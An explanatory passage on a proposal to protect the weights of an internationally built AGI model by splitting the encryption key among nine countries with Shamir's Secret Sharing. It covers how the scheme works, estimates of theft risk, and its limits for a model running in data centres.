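Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes encrypting the weights of a jointly built model and giving a part to each of nine proposed founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. It suggests a method such as Shamir's Secret Sharing, which divides a secret so that a chosen number of shares can rebuild it and fewer reveal nothing.

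The simplest version needs two shares. The secret is the height at which a hidden straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each member gets a different point on the line. Any two members can combine their points to determine the line and therefore the secret, but one point alone is consistent with every possible height. Schemes that require more shares use curves that take more points to determine. Each share is as large as the secret, so if a 2-terabyte model were divided this way, every member would have to store a 2-terabyte share. It is easier to encrypt the weights normally and divide only the key, which is tiny.

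If any five of the nine shares could rebuild the key and each member had an independent 20 percent risk of having its share stolen in a year, the yearly risk of a thief collecting enough shares would be about 2 percent. Requiring all nine would make theft much less likely, but any member could then lock out the rest by losing or withholding its share. The protection also depends on the members using different systems. If one software flaw had a 10 percent chance of exposing all nine shares, the risk would be at least 10 percent, even if rebuilding the key took every share.

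Splitting the key protects stored copies and prevents any one government from taking the model for itself. It gives much less protection to a model in use, because the chips need the decrypted weights to run it. A thief would do better to attack a working data centre than to collect five shares of the key. The same proposal would put half the data centres in the United States and spread the rest among the other members. If several of these centres ran the model, a thief could steal it from any of them.
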